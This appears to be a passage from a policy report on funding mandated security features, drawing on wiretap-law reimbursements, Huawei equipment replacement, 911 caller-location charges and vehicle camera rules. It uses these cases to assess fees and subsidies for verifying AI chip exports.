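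In August China approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Nvidia still leaves Chinese data-centre sales out of its revenue forecast, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

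The government does not seem to have published how much the charge has raised. Eastland gives a figure of $2.4 billion for Nvidia's Chinese sales of less-advanced chips in the three months to October. If the charge applied to all of those sales, it would have raised about $600 million from Nvidia that quarter, which is a rough upper limit. The actual amount may be much lower, since the tariff may not cover some of the chips sold. Customs revenue goes to the Treasury, and BIS has no special claim on it.

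### Who bears a charge on revenue

A charge on revenue affects prices differently from a fixed cost per chip. Suppose an H200 costs $6,250 to make, sells for $25,000 and faces straight-line demand, and that Nvidia sets a separate price for China. After a 25 per cent charge, Nvidia's profit on each chip is 0.75 × price − $6,250, or 0.75 × (price − $8,333). So it will set the same price as if the chip cost $8,333 to make and there were no charge.

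That is $2,083 more than the real cost. With straight-line demand, Nvidia passes on half of the difference, so the price rises by about $1,042 to $26,042. The charge on each chip is about $6,510. Chinese buyers pay 16 per cent of it through the higher price, and Nvidia pays the other 84 per cent.

Nvidia publicly praised the arrangement because it would still earn about $13,300 in gross profit on each chip, compared with nothing under a ban.

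### Could exports pay for enforcement?

The possible revenue is large compared with BIS's budget. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. At $6,510 a chip, the charge on about 69,000 chips would cover the 2027 request. If ByteDance and Tencent bought all 200,000 chips in their allowances and the charge applied to every one, it would raise $1.3 billion. The charge might not apply to chips that go directly to data centres outside China.

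BIS carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 overseas checks a year in the early 2020s, on all kinds of goods, not just AI chips. At $50,000 a visit, the price assumed earlier for a private audit, another 1,500 visits would cost $75 million, which the charge on about 11,500 chips would cover.

A direct charge faces two legal obstacles. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. If the government grants a licence only to a company that promises 15 per cent of its revenue, the payment looks like a fee for the licence. The government could argue that the company volunteered the money, but this argument is weak because the company's sales depend on getting the licence.

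The other obstacle is the Constitution, which bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The ban might not have applied to H20 chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, because they would never have left an American state. It is more likely to apply to H200 chips that stop in the United States on the way. That stop lets the government tax the chips as imports, but it also strengthens the argument that the tax is really aimed at exports, especially as chips that stay in the country are exempt. According to HotHardware, an import tariff is less likely to face legal scrutiny. That may well prove right in practice, because Nvidia, the company with the best reason to sue, wants to make the sales.

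The Constitution does permit a user fee on exports if it pays for a service the government provides. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld a 25-cent stamp on packages of tobacco meant for export. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on the value of the tobacco. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the court rejected a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of exported cargo, because that value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port.

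By that reasoning, a fee for monitoring AI chips should depend on what the monitoring costs. Suppose a landmark network costs $12.5 million a year and the extra BIS staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate cost $3 million. Spreading those costs over 250,000 exported chips would make the fee $62 per chip, or 0.25 per cent of a $25,000 price. The 25 per cent charge is about a hundred times higher, so it would be very hard to defend as payment for a service.

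Congress would probably need to pass a law even for the $62 fee. The ban on licence fees might not cover a separate charge for monitoring after export, but an exporter could argue that monitoring is part of the licence. BIS would also need permission to keep the money, because agencies must normally pay what they collect into the Treasury. An exporter might object that the public benefits from the monitoring and the exporter does not. One answer is that the exporter in the stamp case paid for proof that it was entitled to ship untaxed tobacco.

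A flat fee would also give BIS less financial reason to approve exports than a share of revenue would. If BIS depended on a percentage of Chinese sales, it would have more money when it approved more exports and less when it refused them, which is a poor incentive for an agency whose job includes refusing exports. If the fee only covered the cost of monitoring each chip, BIS would make no net gain from approving its export.

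### Should taxpayers help a company this profitable?

Public money for chip security could easily go to companies that do not need it. Nvidia made a net income of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, it earns the budget BIS requested in about 15 hours, and the $100 million assumed for developing a guarantee processor in less than three and a half hours. Nvidia also built Fleet Intelligence without a known subsidy, so a grant might pay for work it would have done anyway.

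Nvidia's ability to pay doesn't give it a reason to start. It could wait for a mandate, argue over the details and then have several years to comply. A public contract could start the work before Congress agreed on a mandate. There is a precedent for public funding, since Congress offered to reimburse telephone companies for changes that made wiretaps possible. The feature would take four to eight years to spread, so starting a year earlier may be worth more than the money.

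Public money can also buy rights that Nvidia would not normally give away. A grant could require the recipient to publish the design, let experts try to break it and allow competitors to use it for free. If the government paid for a guarantee processor on those terms, small designers would gain far more per chip than Nvidia because they have fewer sales to spread the development cost over, though they would still have to fit the processor to their own products.

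## Wiretap access and Huawei replacement: when government reimbursed telephone companies

Congress has twice offered American telephone companies public money to change their equipment for security reasons. In 1994 it wanted police to still be able to wiretap the companies' networks, and from 2020 it wanted small carriers to remove Chinese equipment from theirs. Both programmes ran years late, partly because of funding problems.

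### A wiretap law with a dividing date

Police could once tap a telephone by attaching wires to a terminal post. Mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made this much harder. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which investigators had met these problems, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The largest named group, 54 cases, involved mobile networks that could not handle enough taps at once.

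Congress responded that October with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The act required carriers to build networks that could isolate a suspect's calls, identify the numbers at each end and send both to police at another location without alerting the suspect. It did not expand police authority to wiretap.

The act divided costs according to when equipment was installed. For equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the Attorney General could agree to pay carriers "all reasonable costs directly associated with the modifications" needed to meet the act's capability requirements. If the government did not pay, the law treated that equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it.

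Carriers had to pay to make equipment installed later comply, with a narrow exception. A carrier could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". The Attorney General could then pay the extra cost. If he declined, the law treated the equipment as compliant, as it did older equipment that the government had not paid to upgrade.

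Congress authorised $500 million. About $103 million reached the fund in fiscal 1997, and almost all the rest came in fiscal 2000 and 2001.

The dividing date fell ten weeks after the act became law, long before anyone had settled what a switch, the specialised computer that connects calls, had to do to comply. The industry published a technical standard in December 1997, but the Justice Department wanted nine more functions. The FCC required six of them, the industry went to court, and the FCC did not settle the matter until April 2002. A carrier that bought a switch in 1996 was therefore responsible for the cost of making it comply, although no manufacturer could yet have sold it a compliant one.

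The date also led to a lawsuit. In 1998 industry representatives challenged the FBI's definition of "installed or deployed", and the government won in 2000.

### Why the FBI paid the switch manufacturers

Carriers could not write the wiretap software themselves, because it had to run on switches made by companies such as Lucent and Nortel. If the government fully reimbursed carriers for buying the software, they would have little reason to care whether a licence cost $10,000 or $20,000. The FBI's lawyers worried that manufacturers would make large profits from carriers, which would send the bill to the government.

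The FBI instead bought nationwide "right-to-use" licences from the manufacturers, so that carriers received the software free. It hoped to get a volume discount. The law then allowed payment only for carriers' costs, so the FBI included carriers as parties to the contracts. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) gives the approximate amounts:

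| Manufacturer | Paid or committed |
|---|---|
| Lucent | $189 million |
| Nortel | $113 million |
| Siemens | $60 million |
| Motorola | $55 million |
| AG Communications | $30 million |
| Total | $447 million |

The FBI negotiated the price down 39 per cent from the $734 million the manufacturers first requested. The reduction is weak evidence of a fair price, because a seller that expects to bargain can start high. The manufacturers would not give the FBI adequate cost data, so the FBI had to justify the price without it. The Inspector General examined the payments in several audits and each time declined to say whether they were reasonable.

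The licences also let carriers install the free software on equipment from before or after 1 January 1995, so taxpayers paid for part of what the act required carriers to buy themselves.

Even with a licence, a carrier had to load the software, activate it, train staff and sometimes add hardware before a wiretap was possible. The 2004 audit's figures show that carriers had loaded the software on 7,927 of 16,793 switches, or 47 per cent. Dividing $447 million by those 7,927 switches gives about $56,000 each. The FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10 to 20 per cent of fixed-line switches, compared with 50 per cent of older mobile switches and 90 per cent of newer ones.

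Even those estimates were uncertain. The states, not the federal government, license carriers, and the FCC told auditors it did not know how many carriers existed. Carriers also had no duty to report how many of their switches complied, so the government could not count the compliant switches it had paid for with nearly half a billion dollars.

### Old switches waited for a refund

Auditors asked five fixed-line carriers how many of their switches complied. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published the answers in 2006 without naming the companies:

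| Carrier | Older switches that complied | Newer switches that complied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1,900 | 300 of 300 |
| B | 634 of 634 | 113 of 113 |
| C | none reported | 270 of 270 |
| D | 989 of 1,311 | 380 of 380 |
| E | 1 of 290 | 222 of 222 |
| Total | 1,624 of 4,135 | 1,285 of 1,285 |

These are the carriers' own figures, and carrier C was not sure how old all its switches were. Even so, every newer switch complied, although the carrier had to pay for activation, while only 39 per cent of the older ones did. The carriers whose older switches did not yet comply said they were waiting for the FBI's money.

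Carriers had little to lose by waiting. A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply, but the government had never asked one to do so. The government could not enforce the act against old equipment it had not paid to change, and FCC extensions covered much of the newer equipment. About 1,400 carriers sought extensions in 2000 alone.

The FBI began negotiating with four large carriers in 2003 over the cost of activating the software. One asked for $170 million, far more than was left in the fund, and the FBI called the request completely unjustified. Two others accepted counter-offers of roughly $2,500 a switch in September 2005.

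The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) identifies those two as Verizon and BellSouth, which together received about $4.5 million. An FBI audit had found Verizon's proposal overstated and rejected some of its operating and support costs. The other two carriers, Qwest and SBC, eventually put the software into use without reimbursement for that work. Their earlier claims may have been too high, or they may have decided that further negotiation was not worth the trouble.

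Under Verizon's contract, the FBI paid a fixed price for each switch after the company certified that it had made the change. This kept the FBI from paying for unfinished work or having to audit every expense. But the FBI did not test the switches, so it relied on the carriers' word that the changes had been made.

By this time, suspects had largely moved to mobile phones. Portable devices accounted for 88 per cent of the wiretaps courts authorised in 2004. The Inspector General urged the FBI to reconsider spending its remaining $45 million on fixed-line switches, and in 2007 Congress took back $40.3 million. The final accounts show $451.7 million for licences, $7.5 million for carriers to install and test the software, and $5,037 left over.

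Those accounts leave out a good deal of public spending. By 2006 the FBI had spent about $93 million running the programme, mostly on outside technical experts, and more than $40 million on its own methods of tapping switches for which carriers had no solution. With the $459 million that the fund paid out, the total was roughly $592 million.

### The dispute over the true cost

Before Congress passed the act, the industry estimated the cost at $3 billion to $5 billion, and the FBI's director estimated it at $500 million to $1 billion. Neither side had generally based its estimates on formal engineering analysis. Congress authorised $500 million as a compromise. In 1998 and 1999, the industry's estimates were down to $1.3 billion, but three carriers, GTE, SBC and Verizon, submitted proposals for their own networks that totalled more than the entire $500 million fund.

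The FBI wasn't certain of the cost either. In December 2003 it estimated it would need another $204 million for its most important remaining work. The Inspector General doubted that anyone could estimate the cost very precisely, because the technology kept changing.

Carriers that paid for their own work reported high costs too. One mobile carrier had spent about $14 million and another about $40 million. One fixed-line carrier put its cost at nearly $24,000 a switch, and another at more than $33,000. These per-switch costs are about ten times what the FBI paid Verizon and BellSouth, but the figures may cover different work and nobody audited them. Carriers also had a reason to report high figures in 2005 because the FCC was deciding what they could recover.

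Some carriers tried to recover the money from the police. Agencies and carriers told the auditors that a traditional wiretap cost about $250 and one with the new features about $2,200. One carrier said it was mostly billing for overtime and its investment in hardware and software. The Justice Department argued that the law let carriers charge for carrying out a wiretap, but not for making their networks capable of one.

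Of 82 agencies that carried out electronic surveillance, 31 said carriers' fees limited how much they did. But the fees could not have repaid much of the industry's investment. Police installed 1,273 wiretaps in 2002, not counting intelligence cases or taps that recorded only phone numbers. If each had brought in the extra $1,950, carriers would have collected about $2.5 million, a small fraction of what the second mobile carrier alone had spent. Charging the user of a rarely used feature can discourage its use without recovering what the feature cost.

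### What the FCC let carriers recover

The Justice Department asked the FCC in 2004 to settle who should pay. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) confirmed that carriers generally had to pay to develop and install wiretap features in equipment deployed after 1 January 1995. They could not include that cost in their charges for individual wiretaps, but they could still charge for the work of carrying one out.

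The FCC also declined to create a national surcharge on telephone bills, though it has used such surcharges for other purposes. *FCC Adopts A Second CALEA Order*, a legal summary, said carriers would have to absorb the expense as a cost of doing business. The order made carriers legally responsible for the expense, but they could still raise their ordinary prices to recover it from subscribers, to the extent that competition allowed.

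The FCC extended the act to broadband and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network, and gave all these providers until 14 May 2007 to comply. It chose a single date partly to avoid distorting competition. The shared deadline probably also helped providers pass the cost on to customers, because when all companies face a similar cost at the same time, each can raise its price with less fear that a rival will undercut it. But a small company whose costs per subscriber were higher than a larger rival's could not have recovered all of them.

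A carrier petitioning the FCC for relief from the cost had to show that it had examined every possible solution and that each would impose significant difficulty or expense. Small carriers asked to share one petition and one $5,200 filing fee, but the FCC refused because each company's finances and equipment were different. As of the Inspector General's 2006 audit, the FCC had never granted such a petition.

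Hiring a specialist was cheaper than developing a solution alone, but it was still a burden for small companies. An internet telephone company told the auditors that it had agreed to pay an outside firm about $100,000 for development, $14,000 to $15,000 a month, and $2,000 for each wiretap. At $14,500 a month, the fixed charges come to $796,000 over four years, or about $8 a customer for a company with 100,000 customers and $80 for one with 10,000.

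### Replacing Huawei and ZTE

American officials feared that China's government could use network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE to spy on calls or disrupt service. Many small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of March 2020 created a programme to reimburse carriers for removing and replacing the equipment. That December, Congress provided $1.9 billion and raised the size limit for applicants from 2 million customers to 10 million.

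The sum looked sufficient at first. In a survey that the FCC published in September 2020, carriers that seemed likely to qualify had put their costs at about $1.6 billion. But when they applied, they asked for about $5.6 billion. In July 2022 the FCC approved $4.98 billion, which was $3.08 billion more than it had.

Congress had given priority to carriers with no more than 2 million customers. The FCC approved about $4.6 billion of their costs, but the available funding covered only 39.5 per cent of even that amount. A carrier with $10 million in approved costs would get $3.95 million and have to pay the other $6.05 million itself, or $605 per customer if it had 10,000 customers.

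A carrier that took part in the Huawei programme had to remove all the banned equipment, normally within a year of its first payment, even though the payments were prorated. The wiretap act had exempted old equipment when public money ran out, but the Huawei programme had no such exemption.

Equipment that Congress considered a security threat stayed in use because Congress had funded less than half the cost of removing it. Many carriers obtained six-month extensions from the FCC, often because of the shortage of money, though late deliveries, bad weather and a lack of tower crews also caused delays. In 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned Congress that some carriers might leave the programme or shut down parts of their networks.

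The annual defence act that became law in December 2024 let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, the full amount of the shortfall. The FCC is to repay the loan by auctioning rights to use radio frequencies, and it scheduled the auction to begin in June 2026. Bidders will supply the cash, but taxpayers still bear the cost because the proceeds could otherwise fund other public spending.

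Starting in 2025, the loan allowed the FCC to cover the approved costs in full. Carriers still had to order equipment, hire crews and keep customers connected during the replacement, and some were working under extended deadlines that year. As of early December 2026, the FCC does not seem to have announced that every participant has finished.

### Different payers for old and new equipment

Charging companies for new equipment and the public for old equipment makes economic sense. A company that knows the rule before it buys can plan for the cost, bargain with suppliers and set its prices accordingly. The owner of old equipment bought it under different rules and can avoid the cost only by scrapping it.

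The five fixed-line carriers brought their newer switches into compliance without waiting for an activation payment, which supports the division. But they had free software, and they might not have complied as readily without it. The evidence from mobile carriers is similar and has the same weakness. Three companies reported that all 872 of their switches complied, and all were new enough to be the carriers' own responsibility.

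The division works less well when the old equipment lasts a long time. Of the 14,677 fixed-line switches in the 2004 audit, 80 per cent dated from 1995 or earlier. The rule that excused old equipment until the government paid therefore still covered most of the fixed-line network nine years later. It also gave carriers a reason to delay major upgrades, because upgrading would have ended the exemption, although the audits do not show how many carriers delayed.

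The dividing date should probably depend on when companies can buy compliant equipment, not on when the law passes. One carrier told the auditors that manufacturers needed 18 to 24 months to develop wiretap software. If Congress had set the date two years after a final standard, carriers could have planned for the cost. But taxpayers would have paid for more equipment, and the industry would have had another reason to delay the standard.

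### Do refunds produce inflated claims?

A company that expects a refund has reason to claim too much, because it loses little by asking and may succeed. The wiretap programme is good evidence of this. Manufacturers cut their price by $287 million in negotiations. One carrier asked for $170 million, while two others settled for a total of $4.5 million. Two large carriers complied without the refund they had discussed.

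This evidence doesn't prove that companies invented costs. The $170 million proposal may have covered more switches or more extensive work, and the carriers that paid their own costs also reported large bills. Opening offers are negotiable, and Verizon's proposal shows that an audit can reduce them. But the government was in a weak position because it rarely had cost data or competing offers to compare with the price.

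The Huawei claims are harder to interpret. The smaller carriers' approved costs were nearly three times the 2020 estimate for all likely participants. The offer of money may have encouraged them to ask for more, but the survey behind the estimate covered a narrower group of companies, later rules made more equipment eligible, and equipment and labour prices rose. The FCC's review cut the total by only 11 per cent. The FCC could also check actual spending, because carriers had to submit invoices to be paid.

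Underpaying does not reliably control costs. A company that expects the government to pay only 40 per cent may inflate its next claim, and an honest company may be unable to finish the work. A fixed price for each working unit would give companies a better reason to control their costs, provided that an outsider tests the units. The government would still need good cost data to set the price.

As with telephone switches, the companies that design AI chips control their software. A government could buy location firmware once from Nvidia, as the FBI bought licences from Lucent, but it would need to see Nvidia's costs and make sure that owners turned the feature on. Unlike switches, chips may last only about four years, so a rule for new chips would soon cover nearly all those in use without paying anyone to change old ones. The Huawei programme is closer to an order to fit sealed cases to chips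 already in use, where owners would have a stronger claim to compensation. But chips would lose much of their value while owners and the government argued over the amount. After the FCC approved their costs, small carriers waited 29 months for the law that covered them in full. In that time, a new chip with a four-year life would have used up 60 per cent of it.

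## Locating emergency calls from mobile phones: charges on telephone bills

In 1996 the FCC ordered mobile carriers to locate people who call 911, the American emergency number, but only where the carriers had a way to recover their costs. It dropped that condition in 1999 because it believed the condition was delaying the work. Customers now pay for the system through carriers' prices and separate state and local charges on their telephone bills.

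### A duty that depended on funding

When someone calls 911 from a landline, the call centre can look up the number's address, but a mobile number has no fixed address. In 1994 public safety groups asked for a way to find mobile callers, and the FCC proposed requiring carriers to provide one.

Three public safety organisations and the mobile industry's trade association then asked the FCC to require investment only where a state or local government guaranteed the money, according to Tatel (2001) in *United States Cellular Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Tatel was one of the three federal appeals judges who heard the carriers' later challenge.

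The 1996 order adopted much of this deal. Carriers had 18 months to start telling call centres a caller's number and which cell site had received the call. They had five years to start supplying the caller's own location to within a specified range. But neither duty applied until a call centre that could use the information had asked for it and a way to recover costs was in place.

The FCC did not prescribe how carriers would recover their costs, because nobody disputed that they had to be able to and it wanted states to be free to devise their own methods. A carrier could therefore lawfully do nothing in a state that had not chosen a method, much as the wiretap act did not require carriers to modify old switches until the government paid.

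The trade association later asked the FCC to rule that a state could not meet the condition by telling carriers to charge their own customers. Customers would probably have paid either way, but a state charge would apply to every carrier's customers, so no carrier would risk losing business by raising its price alone.

### Why the FCC removed the guarantee

By 1999 the FCC found that even the simpler first phase was "scarce, and, in most parts of the country, nonexistent". Twenty-seven states had passed laws to fund it, and the other 23 had no funding mechanism. Few state or local governments had legislated for the second phase, which would probably cost more.

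The FCC concluded that the guarantee had become an obstacle and removed it. Mobile carriers, unlike landline companies, could set their own prices, so they could recover this cost like any other cost of doing business. The FCC considered writing detailed guidance on the funding disputes or letting carriers file federal charges, but rejected both.

Call centres still had to find money for their own equipment and staff. Carriers still did not have to provide the service until a centre that could use the location data requested it, so a shortage of public money could continue to delay the service.

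Commenters gave other reasons for the delay: carriers and call centres feared lawsuits, local landline companies were not doing their part, and carriers and call centres disagreed about technology. The FCC answered that Congress had since provided protection from lawsuits, that existing law already bound the landline companies, and that it could mediate disputes over technology.

Evidence from the 27 states with funding laws supports both sides. Passing a law had not been enough to produce the service, which suggests other obstacles. But the FCC also found that carriers and governments in those states were arguing about how much money was adequate and who should administer it. Carriers had no duty to proceed until those arguments ended.

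### The carriers' challenge

United States Cellular, the Rural Cellular Association and Corr Wireless, a rural carrier, took the FCC to court. According to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, their lawyer argued that call centres should have to pay carriers for location service, just as they have to buy an ambulance if they want one.

The carriers relied on a 1996 ruling by the same court, which had rejected an FCC rate structure that made large long-distance companies subsidise smaller ones. They read the ruling to mean that whoever causes a cost should pay it, and argued that call centres had caused this one.

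The court rejected the challenge on 29 June 2001. Tatel wrote that the call centres had not caused the cost, because they are public bodies that gain nothing for themselves from knowing where a caller is. The cause was either the subscribers, who benefit when help arrives, or the FCC, whose order imposed the duty to locate callers.

The carriers also warned that a government that does not pay for a safety feature may require more safety than customers want. The worry is reasonable in economics, but Tatel called the legal argument "breathtaking". By the same reasoning, the government would have to pay carmakers to install seat belts. He wrote that if regulators misjudge what the public wants, the remedy is political.

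He also saw that a guarantee might not change who ultimately paid. A state could reimburse carriers from a charge on mobile customers equal to the price increase the carriers would otherwise have imposed, so customers would pay the same amount either way.

That is true for the average customer, but a carrier with higher costs than its competitors might not be able to raise its price enough to recover them. The rural carriers said they were in this situation.

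The FCC found too little evidence that serving rural areas cost more overall, since some costs, such as construction, might be lower there. Neither United States Cellular nor the Rural Cellular Association had submitted specific financial data. Corr submitted figures only after the 1999 order, and the court had no jurisdiction to consider them. The FCC also doubted that carriers in a competitive industry should pool their costs, because in its view each should pay the costs of the area it chose to serve.

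The court also lacked jurisdiction over the claim that the order took the carriers' property without compensation, because the carriers had raised it too late. The court held that the FCC could remove the guarantee, without deciding how much rural carriers lost as a result.

### Equipment at the tower or in the phone

A carrier could locate callers either by installing network equipment that compared the signals several cell sites received from a phone, or by relying on phones that calculated their own position, for example with a GPS receiver.

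Carriers paid the initial cost of network equipment. The cost depended mainly on the number of towers, so it was higher per customer where each tower served few people. The equipment had the advantage of working with phones that customers already owned.

When positioning was built into the handset, the phone's maker paid first and could try to recover the cost from the carrier or the customer. A carrier that sold phones at a discount might bear part of the cost. The total depended on the number of phones, regardless of where their owners lived. Customers with old phones would not benefit until they bought new ones.

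The figures below are illustrative.

| | City carrier | Rural carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Customers per tower | 2,000 | 200 |
| Network equipment at $20,000 a tower | $10 a customer | $100 a customer |
| Positioning in the handset at $10 a phone | $10 a customer | $10 a customer |

Spread over four years, the cost of the network equipment would be 21 cents a month per customer for the city carrier and $2.08 for the rural carrier. If the two competed for the same customers, the rural carrier could probably raise its price by little more than 21 cents and would have to cover most of the rest itself.

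The real gap might have been larger because many rural carriers had placed their towers in a line along a highway. Distances measured from points on a straight line fit two positions, one on each side of the line, so these carriers would have needed extra towers away from the road. Positioning in the handset would have avoided this expense, but rural carriers told the FCC before the 1996 order that the technology was not yet available. The FCC offered to consider waivers for carriers that the funding arrangements put at a particular disadvantage.

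### What commercial use did to the cost

Phone buyers later wanted positioning for maps and navigation, which gave manufacturers their own reason to include it. Nobody seems to have published figures comparing the unit cost of positioning before and after this change. There are two reasons to expect that the cost due to the emergency-call rules fell.

One is volume, which spreads the one-off design cost over more phones and may also lower the price of the parts.

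The other reason would apply even if the parts never became cheaper. Suppose a receiver costs $5. If buyers would pay nothing extra for it, a rule requiring it has a net cost of $5 per phone. If they would pay $3 extra for a phone with maps, the net cost is $2. If they would pay $8 extra, manufacturers would include the receiver without a rule, and the rule would add only the cost of what else emergency calls require, such as sending the location to the call centre and testing its accuracy.

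In that last case, the customer still pays for the receiver, but as part of a product they want. Counting the receiver's full price as a cost of regulation would therefore overstate that cost. An estimate made before the commercial uses existed could be accurate at the time but out of date a few years later.

The rules may have encouraged commercial uses by putting positioning into more phones sooner, but the size of their effect is hard to know because GPS already had other markets.

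### The charges on telephone bills

Federal rules accept two uses for the separate 911 charge on a telephone bill: supporting 911 services and running call centres. The charge does not directly measure what carriers spend on locating callers. Carriers may instead include that spending in their ordinary prices, where customers cannot see it.

States and other jurisdictions collected $4.03 billion in 2023, according to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024). That is roughly a dollar a month for each of about 335 million residents.

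The charge per line varies widely. NGA's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells 911 systems, describes it as usually less than a dollar a month, but three of the post's seven state examples are more than a dollar.

| State | Monthly charge per line |
|---|---|
| South Dakota | $2.00 |
| Tennessee | $1.86 |
| Oregon | $1.25 |
| Minnesota | No more than $0.95 |
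| Delaware | $0.90 from October 2026, previously $0.60 |
| Connecticut | $0.69 for a single line |
| Colorado | $0.12 to $0.16, plus local charges |

A flat charge is a larger share of the bill on a cheap plan than on an expensive one. Customers with many lines may also pay less per line. In Connecticut, a customer with more than a hundred lines pays about 14 cents for each. New York's state charge on prepaid service is 90 cents per transaction, according to *Future of 9-1-1 in New York State* (2025), a paper from the state's association of counties (NYSAC). Someone who buys service every week would pay about $3.90 a month.

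Carriers collect the charges and pass them on to state or local governments, which do not always check the amounts. Eight states, the District of Columbia and Guam told the FCC that they had no authority to audit carriers' payments. Of the 44 jurisdictions that had that authority, only 13 states and Puerto Rico carried out audits in 2023.

### Money that went elsewhere

A charge with a stated purpose is easier to defend than a general tax, but a legislature can still spend the money on something else. The FCC calls this diversion. In 2023 it identified $215.7 million, or 5.35 per cent of the total, that New Jersey, New York and local governments in Nevada had spent on other purposes. Some of this went to other public safety programmes, but some of New York's and New Jersey's share went to uses that were unspecified or unrelated to public safety.

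The share of 911 charges diverted to other uses fell from 9.70 per cent ($285.0 million) in 2017 (FCC, 2018) to 5.33 per cent in 2022 (FCC, *Fifteenth Annual Report to Congress*, 2023), and the decline had stopped by 2023. The figures are not strictly comparable because the definition of diversion changed. The FCC once counted spending outside the purposes specified for a charge, so a state could sometimes avoid being counted by specifying broader purposes. Since October 2021 it has applied a federal list of acceptable uses, with an optional safe harbour for broader public safety charges that partly support 911.

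New York has diverted money the longest. NPSTC's *FCC*, a news item from a public safety group, reports that the FCC had found diversion there every year since 2009. The state charged $1.20 a month for each mobile device in 2016 and sent about 41 per cent, or 49 cents, to its general fund.

*The 411 on New York's 911 Skim*, from the New York think tank Empire Center, puts the total at more than $1.3 billion out of $3.1 billion over fifteen years. State law reserved only $10 million a year for 911 services, about 6 cents of each $1.20. The rest went to a special fund that could support other purposes. New York has argued that its charge, officially the Public Safety Communications Surcharge, is not a 911 fee.

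The main federal penalty is the loss of grants. NGA reports that West Virginia received none of the $109.25 million available to states in 2019 because of diversion. This is a weak deterrent for a large state. New York was diverting an average of about $87 million a year, and if the grants had been divided by population, it would have received about $6 million once.

Federal grants have also been small compared with the charges. Congress provided $43.5 million under one law and authorised another $115 million in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding the Transition to Next Generation 911 (NG911)*. Together, those sums equal about two weeks' worth of the charges collected in 2023.

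Many states report that they lack money for call-centre staff and new equipment. They spent $532.5 million in 2023 on next-generation 911, an internet-based system that can also carry text, photographs and video. The diverted money would have increased that spending by 40 per cent. Spending barely rose the next year, to $535.1 million, according to the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026).

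### Phones and chips

Like the emergency-call rules, a government mandate for chip location verification would require a function that might also have commercial value. If data-centre operators wanted the same software to warn them of failing chips, less of its cost would be due to the mandate. But phone owners have little reason to defeat a feature that helps rescuers find them, whereas smugglers benefit from keeping chips hidden. A chip feature may therefore need tamper resistance and inspections, which commercial customers are less likely to pay for. The court's reason for charging mobile customers was that they benefit from the service. That reason is weaker for honest chip buyers, because most of the security benefit goes to the public.

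## Equipment required in cars and trucks: how much of the cost buyers paid

American car makers have had to meet federal safety standards since 1968, and the regulator has estimated the cost of most of the parts they added. Researchers know far less about how much of that cost buyers paid. The best evidence comes from studies of tariffs, energy prices and sales promotions, where economists could compare prices before and after a known change in cost.

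### The rear-view camera rule

In the early 2010s, reversing cars and light trucks killed an average of 210 Americans a year, nearly a third of them under five. In 2008 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, to widen the driver's view to the rear. The resulting rule in effect required manufacturers to put a camera and a screen in 10 per cent of the vehicles they made from May 2016, 40 per cent from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018.

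NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) put the cost of a rear visibility system at $43 to $45 for a vehicle that already had a suitable screen and $132 to $142 for one that didn't. The screen made up about two thirds of the higher cost, and many buyers already had one because they wanted a navigation system.

NHTSA expected 73 per cent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule, so it counted only the cost of equipping the other 27 per cent, about 4.3 million vehicles a year. This cost was $546 million to $620 million a year, or $126 to $144 a vehicle, which suggests that most of these vehicles also lacked a screen. The benefits that the agency could express in money were smaller, at $265 million to $396 million a year, including 13 to 15 lives saved annually once nearly every vehicle on the road had a camera. Congress had ordered the rule,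 so NHTSA could not drop it even though the costs exceeded these benefits.

The estimate that 73 per cent of vehicles would have had cameras anyway affects the total more than the price of a camera does. Some manufacturers may have fitted cameras early because they knew a rule was coming. If that explains half of the recent growth, only 59 per cent of vehicles would have had cameras anyway, and the law and the rule would cost $827 million to $924 million a year.

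### How the regulator prices a part

NHTSA's contractors estimate what a part cost to make by buying one and taking it apart. They weigh each piece, identify its material and manufacturing process, and estimate the minutes of labour and the wear on tools. According to *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024), a review of the federal motor vehicle safety standards, NHTSA then multiplies these direct costs by 1.51, which adds 36 per cent for the manufacturer's overheads and profit, then 11 per cent on top of that for the dealer.

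This method puts the cost of a complete camera system from 2010 at $186.44 in 2019 dollars, including about $123 of direct cost. NHTSA calls the result a consumer cost, but nobody measured what consumers paid. The multiplier comes from the long-run accounts of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and using it assumes that the manufacturer earns its usual margin on every part. Simons acknowledges that manufacturers set prices by what buyers will pay. A company facing tough competition on small cars may price them below their full cost and make up the difference on other models.

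The method also allows for costs falling as manufacturers gain experience. NHTSA had estimated the costs of five kinds of equipment twice, some years apart, and found that they fell by about 7 per cent each time total production doubled. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for seat belts to 13 per cent for antilock brakes. At the average rate, the cost of the camera system falls to $132.34 by the 2019 model year.

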